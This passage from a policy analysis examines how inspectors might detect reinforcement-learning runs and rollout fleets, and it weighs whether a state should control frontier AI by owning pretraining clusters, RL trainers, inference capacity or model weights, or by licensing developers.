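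| Evidence | Who has to cooperate | What it exposes about customers | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring weight updates | operator of the rollout site | little from traffic volumes; possibly prompts and answers in an audit | apparently not on an RL run |
| The trainer's signature | owner of the training cluster | almost nothing | on up to eight chips and in simulations, but not on RL |
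| Usage logs | company that runs the model | identities, amounts of use and sometimes text | in commercial use, but apparently not for finding rollouts |
| Developer's records | developer | nothing if tasks are artificial; sessions if it trains on them | developers use them, but there seems to be no public test as evidence |
| Cloud provider inspection | cloud provider | which customers rent which machines and how they move data | apparently not for this purpose |

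The weight updates may be the clearest sign of training when the trainer and the rollout fleet are far apart. Composer 2's rollout fleet received a new version of the model every few minutes, whereas a serving fleet might load a new model every few weeks. An update of 50 gigabytes every ten minutes, which is plausible for Composer 2, averages 83 megabytes a second. A million tokens of customers' text a second, at four bytes per token, is about 4 megabytes a second. Images, backups and other services would make the difference less obvious, and a large transfer might not contain weights.

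*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to check such transfers. Devices on every cable into and out of a data center would record a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes. An auditor could later demand the original data and have it checked against the hash at a separate facility designed to limit who sees it. If that worked, the auditor could establish that a transfer contained new weights or that rollouts had gone to a trainer. But devices at the edge of the site wouldn't record updates that stay inside it, and Beam's trainer and rollout fleet were probably close together.

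Loading new weights might also show in the rollout fleet's power draw. If many of Composer's inference servers paused together to load each version, the site's power draw would dip every few minutes. Nobody seems to have published a test of this. Kimpson and colleagues' detector would miss the dips because it detects cycles of about a second.

It helps to look for the trainer first, since every RL run needs one and fewer sites can house it. However, the same detector might miss it because training steps can be slow. A step of Composer's training took minutes, although the calculations within a step may have a faster rhythm. An inspector who found a trainer would have good reason to ask where its rollouts came from, but couldn't locate the fleet from the trainer's power draw.

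An inspector could answer that question most directly from the developer's own records. Records like Beam's, which linked each token to a version of the weights, could show which machines took part, when, and how many rollouts they produced. But the developer has the strongest reason to falsify these records, so the inspector would need other evidence to check them against.

A cloud provider can supply some of that comparison. In Composer 2's case, Amazon could presumably see the repeated transfers of weights in its storage records, and Fireworks knew it was producing rollouts. Neither company would need to read ordinary customers' conversations to confirm the arrangement. This check is much weaker when one company owns the trainer, the serving fleet and the storage, because there is no outside provider to ask.

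### What is ready to use

Ansari rates 20 methods of governing inference by how ready they are. Usage records, logs of the region that handled a request, and customer identification receive the highest rating, "currently deployable". The rating means that major companies already offer the underlying technology, not that an inspector has used it to find a rollout fleet. Region logs, for instance, show where a provider routed a request but don't prove which chips processed it.

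How long companies keep these records also matters. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Beam's main RL run lasted about four weeks, so the first records might already be gone if an inspector arrived shortly after such a run ended. Keeping logs longer would help, but companies would then hold more information about ordinary customers. Ansari thinks monitoring individual requests is closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and finds the law on it unsettled.

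Cryptographic methods might reveal less. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it is running. Ansari expects its use for inference to be feasible in about two to three years. Gloria Z is less sure that governments could accept the security assumptions (*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, 2026). Certificates showing exactly which weights produced each output would be especially useful for detecting RL, because those from a rollout fleet would show new weights every few minutes. Ansari expects such certificates to be feasible in roughly five to ten years.

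In Ansari's taxonomy, "workload classification" means recording which expert sub-networks a model uses, in order to distinguish kinds of inference. It doesn't separate inference from training. Ansari rates this method "near-term" and power monitoring "speculative", but the second rating applies to measuring the energy of individual requests, so it doesn't conflict with the research on meters for whole buildings.

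These ratings are judgments based mostly on company documents and published research, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figures come from experiments. A second person rated seven of the 20 methods and agreed exactly with Ansari on five, which shows that the scale is reasonably consistent but not that the methods work. Ansari also judged how well each method would work against different opponents. None was adequate against a state-level operator running its own infrastructure, and only three gave partial protection. A frontier company that owns its data centers might pose a similar problem, since an inspector would depend on the company for most of the logs.

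Every method also requires the inspector to know where the chips are. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking agreements between rival states, does not cover undeclared data centers, though it calls them a very important problem. Undeclared data centers are a bigger problem for RL than for pretraining because a developer can split a rollout fleet among sites much smaller than a pretraining cluster.

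## What would a state have to own or license to control the frontier?

A state would get more control over the frontier by licensing developers than by buying training clusters. Some leading laboratories rent nearly all their chips, and a company can do reinforcement learning or sell test-time compute on machines that look no different from others. A licence applies to the developer wherever it trains or runs its models. But the state would still have to find unlicensed work, which is much harder to detect on rented chips than in a building that draws a gigawatt.

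The state could draw the line around pretraining clusters alone, around RL trainers too, or around all large inference capacity as well. It could instead control the weights of frontier models wherever anyone holds them, or license what developers do, whoever owns the machines. Three cases show how these options differ:

- An integrated laboratory pretrains a model and runs RL on its own sites.
- An RL company takes an open-weight base model, as Cursor did for Composer 2, and trains it on rented fleets.
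- A heavy user buys a great deal of test-time compute on a model that another company serves.

| What the state controls | Integrated laboratory | RL company | Heavy user | Private business affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining clusters | needs permission for a new base model, but not for RL elsewhere | unaffected | unaffected | a few very large sites, including their work for customers |
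| Pretraining clusters and RL trainers | needs permission for all large training runs | needs permission, if the state finds the trainer | unaffected | possibly thousands of smaller clusters |
| All large inference capacity as well | fully covered | covered unless it goes abroad | covered only if the state limits each customer | most of the AI cloud |
| Frontier weights | covered wherever the model goes | free to use the base model, but may lose the result | covered through the company that serves the model | a few developers and the clouds that host their models |
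| The developer's activity | fully covered | covered, if it applies or gets caught | covered only if the licence has terms on serving | no property, but much of each developer's work |

### How many chips are involved

Analysts measure fleets of different AI chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak computing power of one NVIDIA H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of this capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent, and the total was probably still below half with the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta included.

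In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) published median estimates for each laboratory: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of 16 million or 51 percent of 12 million. The individual figures are quite uncertain, and DeepMind's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The rest of the world's chips serve smaller developers, open-weight models, video generation, biology, robotics and social media recommendation systems.

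Final training runs occupy far fewer chips. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, and final runs took 9.6 percent of its R&D compute spending in 2024. If both shares held at the end of 2025, final runs occupied on average:

1.74 million × 0.5 × 0.096 ≈ 84,000 H100-equivalents

That is about 0.5 percent of the chips then operating. A run uses many more chips than the average for a few months and then none, so the state would need a much larger site than the average suggests.

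Large sites do several jobs at once. In Epoch AI's site-by-site data for early June 2026, seven sites had at least 300,000 H100-equivalents each, or about 3.65 million together. If the world's operating stock had kept tripling each year from 16 million, it would have been about 26 million by then, and the seven would have had 14 percent of it. The Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, cost about $35 billion for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At the same price, $50,000 each, the seven sites would cost about $180 billion. By comparison, the American government's 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel was a $10 billion investment, as Dolan notes in *Automatic for the people?*

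### Pretraining clusters only

The state first has to decide how large a pretraining cluster is. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 30 percent of that speed, finishing the run in 90 days would take:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 215,000 H100-equivalents

A threshold of 300,000 would therefore miss a company that did the same run on 150,000 over about 130 days. At a threshold of 100,000, the run would take more than six months on any private site, but the state would have to buy 25 sites instead of seven. Two of the 25 are in China and Malaysia.

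Any fixed threshold also quickly becomes outdated. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In Epoch AI's June projections, the number of sites with at least 300,000 H100-equivalents rises from seven to 25 by spring 2028. The state will end up owning many ordinary serving centers if it keeps its threshold, but raising the threshold along with the record will allow companies to pretrain a model the size of Grok 4 on private sites.

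An integrated laboratory would need the state's permission to pretrain a new model at full scale, but it could then take the base model elsewhere for RL unless its contract with the state forbade this. The RL company and the heavy user wouldn't need the state's clusters. Many smaller pretraining runs wouldn't need them either. For example, Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 GB300 chips, or about 15,000 H100-equivalents.

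Even this narrow definition covers much private business. Cursor and Anthropic use the Colossus 2 site in Memphis along with its owner, SpaceXAI. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. It also says companies may use the same center for experiments, training and serving models. A statute would have to specify whether the state took the whole campus, one building or only the chips connected for training.

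Enforcement is easiest here because the sites are conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A government with access to electricity records could estimate capacity much more accurately.

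### Pretraining clusters and RL trainers

If the state also controlled the trainers, it would have control over the RL company. The company could still produce rollouts on rented fleets, but it would need a state-controlled machine to update the weights. The state could then require a copy of each checkpoint or stop the run.

Trainers can be too small for a state to find easily. Beam's had 1,920 chips, or about 4,800 H100-equivalents. Based on the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), they would draw about 4 megawatts, while Epoch AI's list of data centers generally starts at around 100 megawatts. The estimated 26 million H100-equivalents operating in June 2026 could form more than 5,000 groups of this size. This is an upper limit on the number of possible trainers, because many of those chips are unsuitable or already in use. The state couldn't identify trainers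 from satellite images, so it would need inspectors to classify work inside private data centers. Nobody has yet shown that the methods for doing this are reliable for RL at commercial scale.

The state would also become deeply involved in research. Laboratories run most of their experiments on the same kinds of chips, so an official who rationed trainers would influence which ideas they could try. The R Street Institute, arguing against government control, cites OECD reports that state-owned enterprises suffer from "undue hands-on and politically motivated ownership interference". The danger of interference seems greater with RL than with pretraining, because a public board might review a few pretraining runs a year but would have to review RL experiments continually.

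The heavy user would remain outside the line, since nothing it does changes the weights.

### All large inference capacity

If the state also took over large inference sites, it would own most of the AI cloud. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. At New Carlisle's price, 26 million H100-equivalents would cost about $1.3 trillion. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates for mid-2025 put about half of Meta's in recommendation systems, so the state would also own computers that don't run frontier models, such as those that choose posts for Instagram.

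This line covers the rollout fleets of both the integrated laboratory and the RL company, unless they use chips abroad. It also covers the machines that serve the heavy user, but the state could own those machines without knowing who is using them or why. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on attempts at Erdős's open problems. If all of that had gone to renting chips at $2 an hour each, it would have covered about 150 chips for a month. OpenAI was using roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference at the end of 2025, so a customer this size would be too small to notice in the total.

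To limit heavy users, the state would need records of individual customers and a rule about how much each could buy. It could require private companies to keep the records and apply the rule, so it would not need to buy any chips.

### Frontier weights, wherever they are

A state could own the weights instead and let companies use them on conditions, much as the 1954 Atomic Energy Act let private reactors run on government fuel. State control would then follow a model through pretraining, RL and serving, whatever machines it ran on. It would also cover copies that the developer doesn't fully control, such as the OpenAI or Anthropic models that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer through their own services. Microsoft's serving of these models may use up to about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet.

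This works well for the integrated laboratory. The state could demand tests before release, forbid publishing the weights, or decide which data centers could hold a copy. It could also limit the heavy user by setting the terms on which the model is served.

The RL company is harder to deal with. Its base model is already public, so the state can't recover the copies. If RL makes the model good enough to count as frontier, the state could claim the new weights, but somebody would have to decide when that had happened. For example, it isn't obvious whether Cursor's specialised Composer 2.5 would have counted.

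This line affects few companies, but the state would be taking one of their most valuable assets, so fair compensation could easily exceed the cost of the clusters. Every site that holds a copy would also need very good security. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, whose researchers learned of one case in which attackers had stolen intellectual property from a top American company's AI data center. Even perfect security wouldn't prevent distillation, which trains another model on the original's outputs.

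### Licensing the developer

Under a licensing law, a company would need permission to train or serve a model above some level of computation or capability, on any machines. The licence could set rules for security, testing, record-keeping and release. Licensing suits an industry in which the companies that develop models often don't own the chips they use. Cloud partners own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

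American governments have tried or proposed weaker measures that apply to developers. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the 2023 executive order used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers share safety-test results and information about large clusters. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the proposed Secure AI Act, which would require providers of covered frontier models to give the National Security Agency access to them. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has also reportedly discussed a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. A licence would go further, because a developer couldn't start until the state agreed.

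The integrated laboratory would be easy to license, since the leading developers are well known. The RL company would need a licence if its run were large enough, and its cloud providers could help enforce the rule. At $2 per GPU-hour, Beam's main RL run would have cost about $14 million. A provider would notice an order that size and could ask to see a licence. But a company that divided the order among ten providers would look like an ordinary customer to each, so the providers would have to share their records with the state.

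A licence would affect heavy users only through the company that serves the model. That company might have to identify customers who spend more than a set amount, or get approval for unusually large reasoning budgets. Someone who ran an open-weight model on rented chips could avoid these rules unless the cloud provider applied them too.

Under licensing, companies would keep their property but lose much of their freedom. Much of the R Street Institute's objection to centralised control would also apply, because firms would have a strong reason to please whoever issued the licences. Large laboratories could also handle the paperwork more easily than new competitors. Licensing would give the state wider coverage than owning clusters, but only if the state had competent inspectors, access to cloud records and penalties large enough to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

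### The case for control through pretraining clusters

The best argument for owning only the pretraining clusters is that everything else depends on new base models. RL adds more to a better base model, and even Cursor, which achieved a lot with other developers' base models, has turned to training a much larger model from scratch. A state that decided who could pretrain could let companies do what they liked with existing models, without monitoring every rollout, because they would eventually need a new one.

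Very few sites may be large enough for the next frontier training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. In the June 2026 projections, the only sites that reach that size by the start of 2028 are Meta's Hyperion and one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. By November, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site and OpenAI's New Mexico site to draw more power than Hyperion, so three or four sites may be large enough. At $50,000 each, 2.5 million H100-equivalents would cost $125 billion, so no small company could secretly build a replacement, although chips have been getting about 30 percent more cost-effective each year.

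The owner would also have the base model first, so it could test the model before the company took it away, keep a copy for government use, or refuse to release it. The state would have to write these powers into the contract, but a company with nowhere else to pretrain would find it hard to object. Kalash describes reports of a milder bargain in India, where the government may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support, and argues that a state that supplies computing power may reasonably ask for something back.

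Even temporary control could be useful. If a base model made new kinds of cyberattack possible, a few months' notice would let officials and software companies fix the most serious weaknesses before others had such a model.

### The case against

Other companies already have good base models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. Even if a state refused to license any new pretraining runs, anyone could still download an open-weight model not far behind the frontier and train it further with RL.

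There is also plenty of hardware for it. At the end of 2025, between about 6 and 10 million H100-equivalents were operating outside the five leading laboratories. Beam's largest RL configuration used about 26,000, so the outside chips could have supported between 220 and 380 such runs at once if they had all been free. Most were in use, and rental prices have since risen by around 30 percent, but only a few RL companies would need to find capacity.

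This spare capacity may shrink. In an Epoch AI illustration, which is not a forecast, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. RL would then be less dispersed, and a state could influence more of it through the two companies.

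Foreign clusters are a more lasting problem for a single state. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but even that may be enough for a large pretraining run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 30 percent of peak speed, the site could match Grok 4's training compute in about eight months. An Alibaba site with about 130,000 H100-equivalents would need five months. Both times may be too short, because they assume that the chips work as efficiently in a large cluster as NVIDIA's do.

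How quickly China can build larger clusters depends heavily on American export policy. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million NVIDIA H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Without such sales, shortages of advanced memory would limit Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of NVIDIA's. A state that wanted to control the frontier through its own clusters would therefore also need strict export controls.

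### Which facts decide the question

The most important fact is how long a company can stay near the frontier by doing RL on an old base model. OpenAI reportedly built leading models on GPT-4o for 18 months. If that is typical, a state's refusal to allow new pretraining runs would take a year or two to have much effect. If the gains from RL run out within a few months, the owner of the clusters has far more power. The period may be longer in coding and maths than in other subjects.

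The open-weight gap is almost as important. If foreign developers keep publishing base models four months behind the best, a domestic company that can't pretrain can replace its old model with a newer one, so refusal puts it about four months behind rather than leaving it stuck with the old model. But the gap may be that short partly because foreign developers distill American models. If the American frontier stopped advancing, foreign progress might slow too, though it isn't clear by how much.

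State control also depends on pretraining staying in large, conspicuous sites, as it has so far. Splitting a run among several large sites would weaken a rule based on site size, but defeating the rule would require splitting the run among thousands of small sites.

A state could control the frontier through pretraining clusters even if inference used 90 percent of the world's chips, provided that nobody could do without a new base model. The balance between training and inference therefore matters less than it might seem. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* cites the International Energy Agency's view that AI energy use has shifted decisively towards inference, but also a study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear.

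### Clusters in other countries

Overseas data centers strengthen the case for controlling weights or licensing developers. OpenAI is due to use a site in the United Arab Emirates owned by the Emirati company G42. In June, Epoch AI projected that the site would have the computing power of 250,000 H100 chips by December 2026 and 2 million by 2028. The United States couldn't take ownership of the site through domestic law, but it could make OpenAI's license depend on what the company did there.

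Brookings argues that the risks vary with the workload, the operator and the host country. Host countries may gain influence over American decisions in a diplomatic dispute if they acquire training clusters that would be expensive and slow to replace. The clusters are also vulnerable to attack, as cloud facilities in the Middle East recently were. A rollout fleet is easier to replace, but it holds the latest weights, so stealing them from the fleet would be as serious as stealing them from the trainer.

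This gives a state a reason to keep trainers at home and to set security conditions for inference abroad. CNAS (2025) recommends secure data centers in the Gulf, with safeguards to keep the host countries from overtaking America in AI compute. The United States would still depend on the hosts to some extent. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a possible future in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly while the Gulf relies on American technology.

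State ownership at home could also push companies abroad if it slowed construction. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. The United States and the UAE top its ranking of places to build, but that delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A public board that took a year to approve each cluster would therefore give companies a strong reason to pretrain elsewhere. The government would have to restrict the export of chips or weights, or license the companies' foreign work, to keep its control.

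### Chips, weights or sites as fissile material

Nuclear inspectors account for fissile material by quantity. For any plant and period, they calculate:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 30 and has 85 left, 5 kilograms are missing. A bomb needs several kilograms, so a government can safely let a laboratory have much less than that.

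This calculation wouldn't reveal the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. One copy is enough to run the model on any number of chips, and the state can never be sure that it has recovered every copy. In this respect weights are more like the design of a bomb than the plutonium in it. The 1946 Act dealt with such information separately, by restricting who could receive it.

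Chips are much better suited to this kind of accounting. Only a few companies make advanced ones, and each is a physical object whose absence can be noticed. Brookings notes that standalone H100s and H200s are small enough to smuggle, whereas the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is harder to steal. But chips resemble the equipment that makes fissile material more than the material itself, because training a model doesn't use them up and the same chip can serve a hospital in the morning and produce rollouts at night.

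Sites are the closest equivalent of the production facilities Congress nationalised in 1946. The comparison was convincing when only a few enormous sites could produce a frontier model. A law covering every site that could improve such a model would now include thousands of ordinary data centers, because a trainer may need only a few thousand chips.

Chip time is the only thing in AI that a developer uses up, and a state could require cloud providers to account for it much as nuclear operators account for plutonium. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the records account for 6.5 million, including idle time, an inspector could ask about the other 700,000, which would be enough for about a tenth of Beam's main RL run. This would help find hidden work, but it wouldn't catch an operator who recorded rollouts as ordinary inference for a customer.
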